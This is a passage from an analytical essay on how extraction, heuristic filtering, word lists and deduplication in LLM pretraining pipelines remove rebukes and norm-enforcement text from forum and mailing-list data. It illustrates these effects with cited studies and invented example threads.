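In research cited for comparison, at most 4% of bystanders who saw everyday misbehaviour in person insulted or shouted at the offender. This figure and the one from the petition site have different denominators, because bystanders merely happened to be present, whereas the people on the site had already chosen to sign a petition and write a comment. Some of the gap must come from that choice rather than from how easy it is to be rude online.

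The share of rebukes that are heated is probably higher than 20.62%. Commenters had signed the petition first, so most of them presumably agreed with its complaint, but not every petition accuses somebody of breaking a norm. One of the larger ones opposed the closure of a university's medical faculty. Comments that criticise nobody are probably milder, so including them lowers the percentage. The count of heated comments is also too low because the site's owner deleted some inappropriate comments after users reported them, and because a word list misses sarcasm.

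Some evidence suggests that these people were enforcing norms. Rost and colleagues found that commenters who used words about fairness, such as "injustice", also used more aggressive words, even after adjusting for comment length. People who showed their real names were slightly more aggressive than those who hid them, which would be surprising if they were ashamed of what they wrote. Both effects were small, and the study could not establish what caused them. Rost and colleagues also count hate speech against migrants as norm enforcement when the people writing it believe they are defending society. Some of that speech would be plain abuse by the definition of a norm used here.

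The word list works much like a blocklist, so the study gives a rough idea of how a blocklist would affect angry public criticism. A filter that removed individual comments containing a listed word would delete 21% of the comments. If each page held a petition and all its comments, a filter that removed whole pages would delete 89% of the petitions, because only 11% attracted no aggressive words. The deleted pages would include the third of all petitions that had ten aggressive expressions or fewer, so even a little anger could remove a whole document. Blocklists in real pipelines contain different words, so these figures are not estimates for any actual corpus.

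### Rejected patches on the Linux kernel list

Petitioners mostly criticise people they have never dealt with. Programmers reviewing each other's work are closer to the radio forum, since they share customs and the person who made the mistake is there to read the reply. People who want to change the Linux kernel send a patch, which is the code for their change, to a public mailing list, where maintainers decide whether to accept it. Ferreira and colleagues studied discussions of patches that maintainers had not accepted, where they expected to find conflict.

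The researchers took a random sample of threads from January 2018 to March 2019 and ended up with 262 threads containing 1,545 replies. One researcher read every email in the context of its thread and marked any sentence with a noticeable tone. A second independently coded the 191 emails in which the first had marked a tone. Seven of the 16 tones counted as uncivil: bitter frustration, impatience, irony, mocking, name calling, threats and vulgarity.

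Of the 1,545 emails, all from discussions chosen for their likely conflict, 1,377 (89%) were purely technical, 112 (7.25%) contained something uncivil, and 56 (3.62%) had a noticeable tone but nothing uncivil. The paper's abstract emphasizes that two thirds of the non-technical emails were uncivil, which is correct, but non-technical emails made up only 11% of the total.

Incivility affected a larger share of threads than of emails. Threads with any incivility contained an average of 1.96 uncivil emails, which implies that about 57 of the 262 threads, or 22%, had at least one. A filter that recognised incivility exactly as the researchers did would therefore remove 7% of the emails if it removed them individually, but 22% of the discussions if it removed whole threads. The other 78% of threads contained no uncivil emails, even though they discussed patches that were not accepted.

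A patch can be rejected for containing a bug rather than for breaching a norm. But Ferreira and colleagues also looked at what each uncivil email was replying to, and violations of community conventions were a common cause for both maintainers and the developers who sent in patches. The two groups were angry for different reasons. Developers often objected to the conventions themselves or complained that nobody had told them about a rule. Some of the anger over norms therefore comes from the people being corrected, and a filter that deletes their angry replies also deletes evidence that they rejected the criticism.

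Human coders have a broader idea of incivility than toxicity classifiers do. One maintainer complained that a developer's email program had mangled a patch and made it impossible to apply. Ferreira and colleagues coded this as bitter frustration, which they counted as uncivil. Another maintainer told a developer, "Do not use attachments to fix this problem", which they coded as commanding, a negative tone they did not count as uncivil. Both emails enforce a convention about how to send patches, and neither contains a word that a toxicity classifier is likely to penalise. By contrast, in the email that gave the paper its title, a reviewer tells a contributor in capital letters to shut up, swears at him, and then explains what he did wrong. A toxicity filter would almost certainly remove that email, including the explanation.

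The share of rebukes on the list that a classifier would remove is therefore unknown. The 7.25% is the share of all emails that were uncivil, and many of these would probably pass a toxicity filter. To find the share of rebukes, someone would also have to label the corrections among the technical emails, since "this needs a sign-off line" can enforce a convention in a neutral tone.

The target of an uncivil email most often stopped taking part in the discussion, though a few retaliated and some carried on politely. When the target goes quiet, the thread ends without an apology or any other sign that the criticism was fair, so a learner may get less information from heated rebukes than from calm ones, even when the heated ones survive filtering.

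### Toxicity on GitHub

Studies of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, suggest that strong hostility is rare in software projects. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) found toxicity in 0.76% of more than 124,000 conversations from 340 projects. Toxicity was more common in long discussions and around rejected contributions, where one would expect most rebukes. The 0.76% isn't comparable to the 22% of Linux threads, because the GitHub study measured toxicity in all kinds of conversation, while the Linux study covered only rejected work and counted even impatience.

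Much of this toxicity isn't sanction text. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, ran a classifier built for software discussions over comments from 2,828 GitHub projects and found that profanity was the most frequent kind of toxicity, followed by trolling and insults. Profanity can be aimed at the writer's own bugs rather than at another person. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025), a study of toxic bug reports, has one category for comments that abuse a piece of software and another for variables or functions with obscene names. A filter that removed these would lose no evidence about norms, except perhaps when somebody objected to the name.

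Other work starts from toxic comments and looks at their causes. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), a paper on detecting toxic passages in code review, describes a study in which Miller and colleagues examined the nature, context and aftermath of 100 toxic GitHub comments. Such a sample can show what toxic rebukes look like, but not what share of rebukes are toxic, because it excludes the calm ones.

### Peers and officials

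Official sanctions are often calmer than those from peers. When Reddit moderators remove a post, they can leave an explanation, which typically names the rule and often comes from a template. AutoModerator's warnings are calmer still, because moderators wrote them before the offence happened. A toxicity filter is unlikely to remove such notices, although deduplication is likely to remove identical ones.

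But authority doesn't make people calm. On the Linux list, maintainers sent 86 of the 112 uncivil emails, mostly because more maintainers than developers had sent any (42 against 16). The number of uncivil emails per person did not differ significantly between the two groups. Maintainers also have far more mail to answer. Ferreira and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical maintainer receives hundreds of emails a day. Reddit removal notices are probably polite because of the template rather than the moderator's rank. A maintainer who has to explain the same convention repeatedly, in his own words, sounds more like the regular on the radio forum.

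Where there are no officials, members have to sanction each other themselves. Kollock and Smith (1994) treated Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, as a test of whether people can cooperate without an external authority when each is tempted to free-ride. Studies of reproaches on Usenet show that members did criticise each other's conduct in public. Smith, McLaughlin and Osborne (1997) found that women were more likely than men to criticise uncivil speech, but this finding doesn't give the share of reproaches that were themselves uncivil.

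Usenet etiquette may have affected which rebukes ended up in its archives. Early advice discouraged users from replying publicly to a message in the wrong group, and recommended private mail whenever many people might send the same answer. Considerate users who followed it would have corrected newcomers privately, where a crawler couldn't find the correction. The corrections that remain in public would then come disproportionately from users who didn't care about embarrassing someone. If so, public rebukes are angrier than rebukes in general, and many polite ones are missing before any filter is applied.

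Evidence from GitHub fits the idea that peers enforce norms more angrily when officials are scarce. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* found substantially more toxicity in projects with fewer administrators and less backing from an organisation. This is only a correlation, and the study did not separate rebukes from other toxic comments. But if the pattern holds for rebukes, a toxicity filter would remove more of them from communities with few moderators, where members' own reactions are the main record of the norms. Communities with active moderators would lose fewer rebukes and would still have their removal notices and written rules.

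## Pipeline documents: what extraction and heuristic rules remove

Text extraction and heuristic rules can remove a rebuke before it reaches a toxicity classifier, even though they don't test for anger. Corpus builders publish many of these rules, often with the code that applies them, so anyone can work out what a published rule would do to a given thread. The rules alone aren't enough to determine how many real threads they affect in this way.

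### How extractors choose the main text

Web developers give many HTML elements class names such as "sidebar" or "comment" so they can style them. An extractor uses clues like these to guess which elements hold the main text and which are boilerplate.

Trafilatura, the text extraction tool used for FineWeb, relies mainly on hand-written rules. Its documentation lists two older tools, jusText and readability-lxml, as fallbacks. Its include_comments option, which is on by default, controls whether it extracts comments. The *Python usage* page describes this option as covering comment sections at the bottom of articles.

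When comment extraction is on, Trafilatura looks for a comment section before it looks for the main text, extracts whatever it finds, and prints it after the article, according to its source code. A reader's comment scolding the author therefore ends up in the same document as the article, after the text it responds to.

With the switch off, the result depends on favor_precision, an option that is meant to produce less text with fewer mistakes. If it is on, the program removes the elements it recognises as comments. Otherwise, the comments are still on the page when the program picks the main text, so it may include some of them. The fallbacks can also bring comments back, because they work from a copy of the page made before the program removed any.

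This design suits a news article with a discussion underneath. On a forum, the discussion is the main text, and the program has to work out from the HTML whether a reply is content or a comment. If a forum's software labels every reply as a comment, and a corpus builder has turned comments off and precision on, the program may keep the opening post and remove every reply. The corpus would then include a newcomer's post with the model number missing from its title, but not the reply from the regular who corrected him. In the bumping example, the bump is also a reply, so it would be removed along with the rebuke.

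FineWeb's comment setting therefore matters. Penedo and colleagues released datatrove, the library they used to build the corpus. Hugging Face reports running Trafilatura with the precision option in an early test on one 2019 crawl, but does not give the comment setting. Trafilatura removes the comments it recognises if the setting is off, and adds them after the main text if it is on. The choice probably affected many languages, because *FineWeb2* (2025) used the same extraction step and started from the roughly 60% of documents that FineWeb had rejected as not English.

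Builders may also turn comments off just to save processing time. Trafilatura's documentation suggests a faster combination of settings that leaves out comments and tables, which would appeal to anyone with billions of pages to process.

Other extractors can drop a rebuke even without a setting that excludes comments. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) explain that jusText splits a page into blocks and judges each one by its length, its share of links and how many common function words it contains. This favours full English sentences, so a paragraph explaining a rule is more likely to be kept than a reply that says "Read the FAQ". NVIDIA used jusText to build its Nemotron-CC corpus.

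Resiliparse was built for speed and picks out the main text with simple rules about HTML tags and text patterns. DCLM, an open corpus and a set of experiments on data curation, uses it, as does the Olmo 3 corpus. C4 and the original Dolma used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which keep far more of each page. Comments and menus are therefore more likely to survive extraction in those corpora, and whether they stay then depends on the heuristic rules.

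Some corpus builders keep comments on purpose. For *SWEb* (2024), a corpus of Scandinavian languages, annotators marked the lines worth extracting on 1,380 web pages, following instructions to include user comments on blogs and articles. The researchers then trained a model on these annotations to extract text from other pages. Comments can therefore be extracted if builders decide that they belong to the main text.

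### Extraction scores on forum pages

Most tests of extractors use news articles, which is part of the reason why their handling of forums has had little attention. Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, assembled 2,008 pages of seven types, including forums, and ran 13 extraction systems on them. He scored each page with F1, which combines precision P (the share of extracted words that belong to the main text) and recall R (the share of the main text that the tool extracted):

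F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On articles, Trafilatura scored 0.924 and Resiliparse 0.871. On the 113 forum pages in the development set, Trafilatura fell to 0.575 and Resiliparse to 0.758, and no system reached 0.80. Foley attributes the low forum scores to some systems treating elements with comment-related class names as boilerplate, which removes most of a thread.

An F1 score doesn't show whether a tool left out posts or added menus. If Trafilatura had added no clutter, its precision would be 1, and its forum score of 0.575 would mean a recall of 0.575 / (2 − 0.575), or about 40%. Any clutter would make the true recall higher, so 40% is a lower limit. But Trafilatura usually adds little clutter. Across all page types, it let through 6.6% of the boilerplate phrases that Foley had marked as unwanted, compared with 22.8% for Resiliparse. Its low forum score therefore probably reflects missing posts.

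The forum result calls for caution because the sample is small, a language model drafted the correct answers, and one person reviewed them. Foley also developed one of the leading systems and tuned it on the development set, although this doesn't affect the comparison between Trafilatura and Resiliparse. More importantly, he doesn't state whether Trafilatura's comment switch was on, so we can't tell from the 0.575 how much of a thread a particular corpus lost. F1 here also counts words regardless of order, so a tool could shuffle the replies, breaking up every linked exchange, and get the same score.

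*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that about 72% of test comments survived extraction with Resiliparse. This figure is for comments in general, not rebukes specifically.

The choice of extractor also affects which pages pass later filters. Li and colleagues took the raw pages behind DCLM, extracted them separately with Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, and applied the same filtering and deduplication to each version. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61% survived in only one. In one of their larger runs, Resiliparse yielded 193 billion tokens, Trafilatura 135 billion and jusText 124 billion.

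The differences also clustered by website. For 26.7% of the sites with at least 50 surviving pages, one extractor accounted for 60% or more of those pages. A forum could therefore be common in one corpus and rare in another built from the same crawl, though Li and colleagues don't report results for forums separately.

Builders would not notice such a loss from the usual benchmarks. According to Li and colleagues, DCLM's builders had found that extractors gave similar results and differed mainly in speed, so they chose Resiliparse. In the newer study, the researchers also found no consistent winner on standard tests. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on the Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText versions scored 42.6, 41.9 and 41.2, respectively, on a broad set of language tasks.

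Extractors are known to handle data tables differently, and a gap appeared when the researchers added pages with tables to the training mix and asked the models questions about tables. The average score was 11.9 with Resiliparse, compared with 3.7 for Trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText. Missing comment threads might cause a similar gap in what models know about norms, but a broad benchmark average would not reveal it.

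### Rules for lines and pages

Heuristic rules filter the text the extractor leaves. Corpus builders wrote most of them to remove menus, spam, program code and machine-generated pages, and none of the main rule sets mentions rebukes.

Google's filters for C4 kept a line only if it had at least five words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They dropped lines that mentioned JavaScript, since these are usually warnings to switch it on. They removed a whole page if it had fewer than three sentences, or contained a curly bracket (a sign of code), the dummy text "lorem ipsum" or any word from a public list of obscene words. If a reviewer corrects someone's C code and quotes one line with a curly bracket in it, the filters remove the whole page, including the correction.

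DeepMind's rules for filtering the training data of its 2021 model Gopher, which later builders have widely copied, keep or remove only whole pages. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, averaging 3 to 10 characters each. At least 80% of the words must contain a letter, and the page must include at least two of eight very common English words, such as "the" and "with". The rules remove a page if it has more than one hash sign, or more than one ellipsis, for every ten words, if over 90% of its lines start with a bullet point, or if over 30% end in an ellipsis. They also remove a page if repeated lines make up more than 30% of its lines or 20% of its characters, and they set further limits for repeated paragraphs and phrases.

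*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes another set of line rules, which the dataset's builders wrote after looking through text extracted by Trafilatura. The rules discard a line if it is mainly in capitals, consists only of numbers, contains a single word, or is a counter such as "3 likes". They edit lines of ten words or fewer that match a pattern typical of buttons, such as "sign-in" or "items in cart". If the flagged lines contain more than 5% of a page's words, the rules discard the whole page.

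FineWeb uses filtering rules from C4 and Gopher but omits C4's end-punctuation rule, which would have removed about 30% of tokens. Instead, it drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, which removes about 10%. It also drops a page if repeated lines make up at least 10% of its characters, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, these three rules remove about 22% of tokens. FineWeb's builders chose them because small models trained on the remaining text scored about one percentage point higher on benchmarks.

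### A six-comment thread, line by line

The invented thread below has 72 words, and each comment takes up one line after extraction. The table shows what the line rules of C4 and RefinedWeb do to each comment, ignoring for now any rule that removes the whole page.

| Comment | Words | C4 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach: "Bump. Does anybody know why my set hums?" | 8 | keeps | keeps |
| Short rebuke: "Read the FAQ" | 3 | cuts (too short, no end punctuation) | keeps |
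| Scolding: "Stop bumping this shit every two hours, people here have jobs." | 11 | keeps | keeps |
| Apology: "Sorry, I didn't see that rule, won't happen again" | 9 | cuts (no end punctuation) | keeps |
| Moderator notice: "THREAD LOCKED: NO BUMPING (RULE 4)" | 6 | cuts (no end punctuation) | cuts (capitals) |
| Calm explanation: "We ask people not to bump because it pushes older questions off the front page. Most of us answer in the evening, so give it a day. The hum is probably a dried-out filter capacitor." | 35 | keeps | keeps |

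C4's line rules keep the bump, the scolding and the explanation. A learner could still tell that bumping draws criticism, and why, but not that the newcomer accepted the criticism or that the moderator backed it. The apology would have been kept if it had ended in a full stop. If the newcomer had only written "anyone??", as in the earlier example, the rules would have removed his post for having fewer than five words, leaving the rebukes with nothing to refer to.

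C4's word list removes the whole page regardless, because the scolding contains a listed word. That also removes the calm explanation and the answer to the newcomer's question about the hum.

RefinedWeb's rules also discard the page, but for a different reason. The moderator's notice is in capitals, and its six words make up 8.3% of the total, above the 5% limit. A thread with a notice of that length would need at least 120 words to be kept, and the rules would still remove the notice. If the moderator had typed in lower case, every comment would have passed, including the swear word.

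Gopher's rules keep the whole thread, but they would delete it without the last comment, because the other five contain only 37 words and the minimum is 50. The rules may therefore delete a short thread in which members snap at a newcomer and move on, while one patient explanation can add enough words to keep the thread, including its ruder comments.

FineWeb's three new rules also keep the thread as it stands, because half of its lines end in punctuation, none repeats, and only "Read the FAQ" is shorter than 30 characters. However, real forum pages contain more than comments. If the extractor also leaves in each poster's username and the date of the post, on separate lines, then 13 of the 18 lines (72%) are short, which is enough for FineWeb to drop the page.

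Usernames put a page at even greater risk under RefinedWeb's rules, because a username on its own line is usually a one-word line. If the posts in a thread average w words, usernames make up 1/(w + 1) of the text, which exceeds 5% whenever w is less than 19. The posts in the invented thread average 12 words, so RefinedWeb would drop the page even without the moderator's notice. C4's rules would remove the usernames but keep the page. An extractor that strips usernames and dates but keeps the posts would avoid the problem, which is one reason the effect of a heuristic rule is hard to predict without knowing which extractor ran before it.

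Quoting causes a similar problem. Forum members often quote the post they object to, which helps a learner by linking the rebuke to the breach. Suppose that two of the replies quote the bump in full, each on its own line. Counting the copies but not the original, repeated lines now make up 80 of the thread's 458 characters, or about 17%. FineWeb's limit is 10%, so it would remove the page. Gopher's limit on characters in repeated lines is 20%, so its rules would still keep it.

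C4's line rules remove rebukes selectively only if rebukes are shorter, less punctuated or more often in capitals than other replies. "Read the FAQ" fails these rules, but so does "Same problem here", which is the same length and isn't a rebuke. Curt one-line rebukes and warnings in capitals probably do differ from other replies in these ways, but rebukes that explain a rule probably don't. On average, there may be little difference. A court ruling should pass nearly all of these rules because its sentences are long and punctuated.

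### When one word removes a whole page

A word list treats forms of sanction text more unequally, since people who are angry swear more. But when the list applies to whole pages, much of its effect comes from the length of the page. Suppose each comment in a thread has a 1% chance of containing a listed word, independently of the others. The chance that a thread of n comments contains at least one is

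1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each comment independently has a 1% chance of triggering a filter that removes whole pages, the filter removes 5.9% of six-comment threads, 39.5% of 50-comment threads and 86.6% of 200-comment threads. A polite correction in a 50-comment thread survives only if the other 49 comments are also clean, which happens 61% of the time. If the filter removed single comments instead, it would delete 1% of the text and leave every calm correction in place.

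The filter mostly removes these threads whether or not they contain rebukes. Suppose a rebuke has a 5% chance of containing a listed word, and any other comment still has a 1% chance. A 50-comment thread with one rebuke then survives 58.1% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a thread with none, a ratio of 0.96. But rebukes often come in groups, and with five the ratio falls to 0.81. The filter is therefore most likely to remove threads in which several members objected to a breach, which are the best evidence that a norm exists.

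Real swearing probably isn't independent from comment to comment, because some forums tolerate it and others don't, and one rude comment tends to lead to another. This clustering makes the overall loss smaller but concentrates it. If all the listed words fall in a tenth of the threads, where 10% of comments contain one, the average rate is still 1%. The filter then removes only about 10% of 50-comment threads, but these include nearly every thread in that tenth. It could therefore remove almost the whole archive of a forum that enforces its customs in rough language, while keeping nearly all of a politer forum with the same customs.

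If the extractor is set to keep the comments under a news article, a single listed word in one comment can cause the filter to remove the article too. Leaving comments out protects the article but loses every reply, so a builder who wants to keep as many articles as possible has a good reason to drop the comments. Applying the word list to each comment separately would keep both the article and the calm replies, but it would still remove any rebuke that contains a listed word.

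## Pipeline documents: what deduplication does to repeated rebukes

Heuristic rules check each page on its own, while deduplication compares it with the rest of the corpus. Deduplication can therefore remove even a polite, properly punctuated rebuke because the same words appear elsewhere.

Three invented texts from the radio forum show how the methods differ. The first is a stock moderator notice of 60 words, or 309 characters:

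> We have locked this thread because it broke Rule 4 (no bumping). Please wait at least 24 hours for an answer before posting again in the same thread. Members here answer in their own time. If you think this was a mistake, please send the moderators a private message instead of opening a new thread.

The second is a ritual rebuke that dozens of members have posted in different threads, "Read the FAQ." The third is a reply that quotes a newcomer's 60-word post in full and adds, "We don't bump threads here, read the rules."

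### Methods that delete passages

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) introduced a way to find identical passages wherever they begin. Their program joins all the documents into one long sequence and builds a suffix array, which lists every position alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the list starts with "a", "ana" and "anana". Two copies of a passage end up next to each other in the list, so one pass through it finds every repeat. If two documents share a run of at least 50 tokens, the program deletes the run from one of them.

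The moderator notice is long enough for this method to delete it from every thread but one, so the other threads show a bump and no response. "Read the FAQ." is far too short to qualify for deletion. The quoted post qualifies if the original is in a different document, as can happen when a forum splits a long thread over several pages. If the program deletes the quotation and keeps the original, the rebuke stays on a page that no longer shows what the newcomer did.

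*Olmo 3* sets a higher minimum of 500 bytes for repeated text, so the 309-character notice stays in the corpus unless the text around it repeats too.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes a harsher version, which deletes all copies of a repeated passage and leaves none. Builders usually split a large corpus into parts, called shards, and search each one separately, so a copy survives if it is the only one in its shard. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, worked out what this does to a passage with C copies scattered at random over N shards. The expected number of surviving copies is

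C(1 − 1/N)^(C−1).

With 100 shards, a notice that appears in ten threads keeps about nine of its ten copies. One that appears in a thousand threads keeps 0.04 copies on average, so it almost certainly vanishes. This method therefore removes the stock sanctions that moderators use most.

C4's builders kept only one copy of any three-sentence span that occurred more than once. Later papers describe the unit differently, as three lines (Penedo and colleagues) or whole paragraphs (Lee and colleagues). This matters for the notice, which has four sentences but might take up only one line. A three-sentence window would catch repeats of it anywhere, but a three-line window would catch them only if the neighbouring lines repeated too. *A Warm Start and a Clean Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports using the three-line version on an Icelandic corpus, which shrank from 8.6 to 4.9 gigabytes. Much of the deleted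 text was clutter such as cookie notices.

Other pipelines delete repeated paragraphs with a Bloom filter, a compact record of what the program has already processed. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. For each paragraph, the program uses several hash functions, which turn text into numbers, to choose a few bits and set them to one. If all of a new paragraph's bits are already one, the program treats it as a repeat and deletes it. A Bloom filter never misses an exact repeat, but it sometimes deletes a new paragraph because other paragraphs have already set the same bits.

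According to *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the corpus of that name, this step removed 18.7% of paragraphs, including empty ones. The builders wanted to remove boilerplate, such as an author's byline under every article. The paper gives no minimum length for a paragraph, so if each comment is a separate paragraph, the step deletes every copy of the notice and of "Read the FAQ." after the first one processed. It also deletes the quoted post, but keeps the rebuke underneath if that is a separate paragraph.

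Newer pipelines look for partial matches. The programs in *FLUX* and *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind DCLM, break each paragraph into overlapping runs of words and check each run against the filter. The *FLUX* program deletes a paragraph if more than 80% of its runs are already in the filter. Suppose the runs are 13 words long and the member types his eight-word rebuke on the same line as the 60-word quotation. The paragraph then has 56 runs, and 48 of them (86%) come entirely from the quotation, so the program deletes the rebuke along with the quotation. If he had put a line break before "We don't bump threads here", the program would have kept the rebuke.

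A rebuke such as "Read the FAQ" is too short for deduplication that compares 13-word runs. *MINT-1T* (2024), which describes a corpus of text and images, reports that short lines such as "Skip to content" survived its 13-word pass for this reason. A second pass searched for exact repeats, but only within 2% of each Common Crawl snapshot at a time, so that it would catch mostly very common lines. A stock rebuke popular on only a few forums would probably escape it.

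### Matching whole documents with MinHash

MinHash is the usual method for finding near copies of whole documents. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Gopher, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose builders used it. FineWeb's version works as follows:

1. The program breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together.
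2. It applies 112 hash functions to every run and keeps the lowest value that each function produces. For any one function, two documents have the same lowest value with probability s.
3. It sorts the 112 values into r = 14 bands of b = 8. Two documents match if all eight values agree in at least one band.
4. It groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one document from each, chosen at random.

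All eight values in a band agree with probability s^b, so the chance that two documents match is

1 − (1 − s^b)^r.

With 14 bands of 8 hashes, two documents with a similarity of 0.75 have a 1 − (1 − 0.75⁸)¹⁴ chance of being matched, or about 77%. The chance is 56% at a similarity of 0.70 and 98.8% at 0.85. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20, which makes the cut-off sharper. By the same formula, their settings match about 30% of pairs at 0.70 and 76% at 0.75. They then required a second, more exact comparison before calling two documents duplicates.

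Two threads that share only the notice have a much lower similarity than these. If each has 600 words, it contains 596 five-word runs, and they share the 56 that lie within the notice. Their similarity is 56 / (596 + 596 − 56), or about 0.05, and the chance of a match is roughly one in two billion. The notice therefore stays in both threads, next to the bump that prompted it. "Read the FAQ." and the quotation are just as unlikely to be removed.

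The exception is a page that contains little besides the notice. If moderators remove the original post and leave an eight-word title above the notice, two such pages have a similarity of 0.78, and MinHash matches them 87% of the time. It would therefore delete most of these pages, which no longer showed the breach anyway.

Document-level deduplication can also remove repeated rebukes when each comment is a document. Dolma split Reddit threads into separate posts and comments because small models trained on that format did better on benchmarks. It then removed identical comments, partly to reduce copypasta (text that people repeatedly paste as a joke). Long stock notices would be removed too. The 309-character notice and "Read the FAQ." would already have failed the 500-character minimum for comments.

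The table shows what each method does to the three texts in an ordinary forum thread, leaving aside every other filter.

| Method | Moderator notice | "Read the FAQ." | Reply with quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact substrings of 50 tokens | leaves one copy or none | keeps | may cut the quotation, keeps the rebuke |
| Three-sentence spans | leaves one copy | keeps, unless the sentences around it repeat | may cut the quotation, keeps the rebuke |
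| Exact paragraphs | leaves one copy | leaves one copy | cuts the quotation, keeps a rebuke in its own paragraph |
| Paragraphs with over 80% familiar runs | leaves one copy | keeps | cuts both if they share a paragraph |
| MinHash on whole documents | keeps | keeps | keeps |

### Repetition as evidence that a norm is widely upheld

When a passage-level method deletes a repeated rebuke, the corpus loses a response to a particular breach and evidence of how many people objected. The same objection from 40 members is much stronger evidence of a norm than an objection from one, though nobody appears to have tested this on a corpus. If all 40 wrote "Read the FAQ." and the program kept only one copy, possibly from another forum, the norm would look no better supported than one person's preference.

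The loss depends on how formulaic the rebukes are. If forty members each object in their own words, deduplication keeps all 40 passages. Deduplication therefore understates only the norms that people enforce with set phrases. Breaches can be formulaic too. Exact paragraph deletion would reduce thousands of "Bump." comments to a single copy, just as it does with the ritual reply. It would do the same to friendly phrases such as "Welcome to the forum!", so it removes sanctions disproportionately only if they are more repetitive than comparable replies. That is likely for moderator notices but doubtful for rebukes between members.

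None of these pipeline papers measures how much sanction text is lost to deduplication. Lee and colleagues write that they did not investigate the negative consequences of their method, but they mention a similar risk. Because attributions often repeat across documents, deduplication might remove an attribution and leave the content it belongs to.

There is a good case for removing most of these repeats. Lee and colleagues argue that two people rarely express an idea in identical words unless one copied the other or both quoted the same source. On this view, a stock notice that appears in a thousand threads was written once, by the moderator who drafted it. The copies show that people broke the rule a thousand times, but not that a thousand people uphold it. If Common Crawl has saved the same page 20 times, the 20 copies of a rebuke on it all record the same event.

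Raw counts can also give a text more weight than any norm deserves. One 61-word sentence of filler about wedding designs appears 61,036 times in C4's training text. When Lee and colleagues trained models on the original C4, over 1% of the tokens the models generated without a prompt belonged to long passages copied from the training data. Deduplication cut that share roughly tenfold. A model trained on thousands of copies of a notice may simply learn to recite it.

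The argument from copying is stronger for long passages than for short ones. Wang and colleagues inspected samples of repeated text and concluded that long repeats tend to be templates or copied passages, while people can arrive at short ones independently. By that standard, a 50-token threshold is about right, since it removes the notice and keeps "Read the FAQ." Exact paragraph deletion removes both, so it discards short rebukes that people probably wrote independently.

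But even if the notice should count only once as evidence of how many people uphold the rule, deleting it from 999 threads leaves 999 bumps that seem to have gone unanswered. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* discusses a gentler option, masking the repeated passage, which keeps it in the model's input without training the model to predict it. The model would still get no practice in predicting that a notice follows a bump, but it could learn from the intact exchange how people react to the notice.

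### Deduplicating within and across crawls

Builders must also decide whether to compare documents only within one crawl or across all crawls. Penedo and colleagues first applied MinHash across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, working backwards from the newest. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. To their surprise, models trained on the result scored little better than models trained on text with no deduplication.

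The FineWeb paper then compared the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication in a 2013 snapshot with 171 billion tokens from the discarded part, which had been deduplicated separately. The model trained on the discarded text was better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages, presumably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better results, so FineWeb uses that method.

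A thread that stays online for ten years can therefore appear in FineWeb many times. Each copy contains both the breach and the rebuke, so copying doesn't change the proportion of the thread's breaches that draw criticism. But forums that survive gain a larger share of the corpus relative to those that close, whether or not more people share their norms.

The researchers also tried deleting repeated lines across all snapshots, on top of the separate passes. Keeping one copy of each line removed 77.8% of tokens, and keeping one copy of each three-line span removed 80.9%. Models trained on either result scored worse on benchmarks, and FineWeb uses neither method. This happened to benefit sanction text, since the first rule would have deleted nearly every "Read the FAQ." that had a line to itself.

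### Pipelines that keep a count

Some recent pipelines remove duplicates but record how many there were. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes storing this number with each document, on the grounds that a much-reposted article may be worth more than one nobody shared. *K2-V2* (2025), which covers a later model in the series, describes removing near-duplicates across the whole corpus and then repeating selected documents so that the builders control the proportions.

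*FineWeb2* calls this repetition "rehydration". Its builders checked how often their quality filters rejected documents from duplicate clusters of each size. In most languages they looked at, the filters rejected unique documents and very heavily duplicated ones most often, so the builders gave those a weight of 1. They gave documents from the cluster size with the lowest rejection rate a weight of 10, which means each appears ten times in training. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a similar scheme for a corpus of European Portuguese. It gives larger clusters more weight but caps the weight of very large ones, which are often spam or boilerplate.

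These schemes count copies of whole documents, so they can't restore the count for a rebuke that is repeated across different documents. If "Read the FAQ" appears in 40 distinct threads, each thread is its own cluster with a count of one.

Wang and colleagues, who work at Tencent, do count passages. Their program allows each repeated passage a number of copies that depends on its frequency and length. If g is the expected number of survivors from their shard formula, with N set to 33.3, and L is the length in characters, the allowance is

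1 + (g − 1) × max(0, 1 − L/512),

rounded up, with a minimum of one. The last sentence of the moderator notice has 119 characters. If it occurs five times in the corpus, the program keeps four copies, and if it occurs 33 times, it keeps ten. If it occurs 200 times, it keeps one. Beyond a certain point, more repetition leaves fewer copies, so a learner would rank the most common version as the rarest. Short rebukes fare better, because the program deletes nothing unless at least 100 consecutive characters are due for removal.

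The variable allowance improved benchmark scores. Models trained on educational web text averaged 52.90 with it and 52.14 when the program kept exactly one copy of each passage. Its advantage over an exact-substring method, which scored 52.79, was slight.

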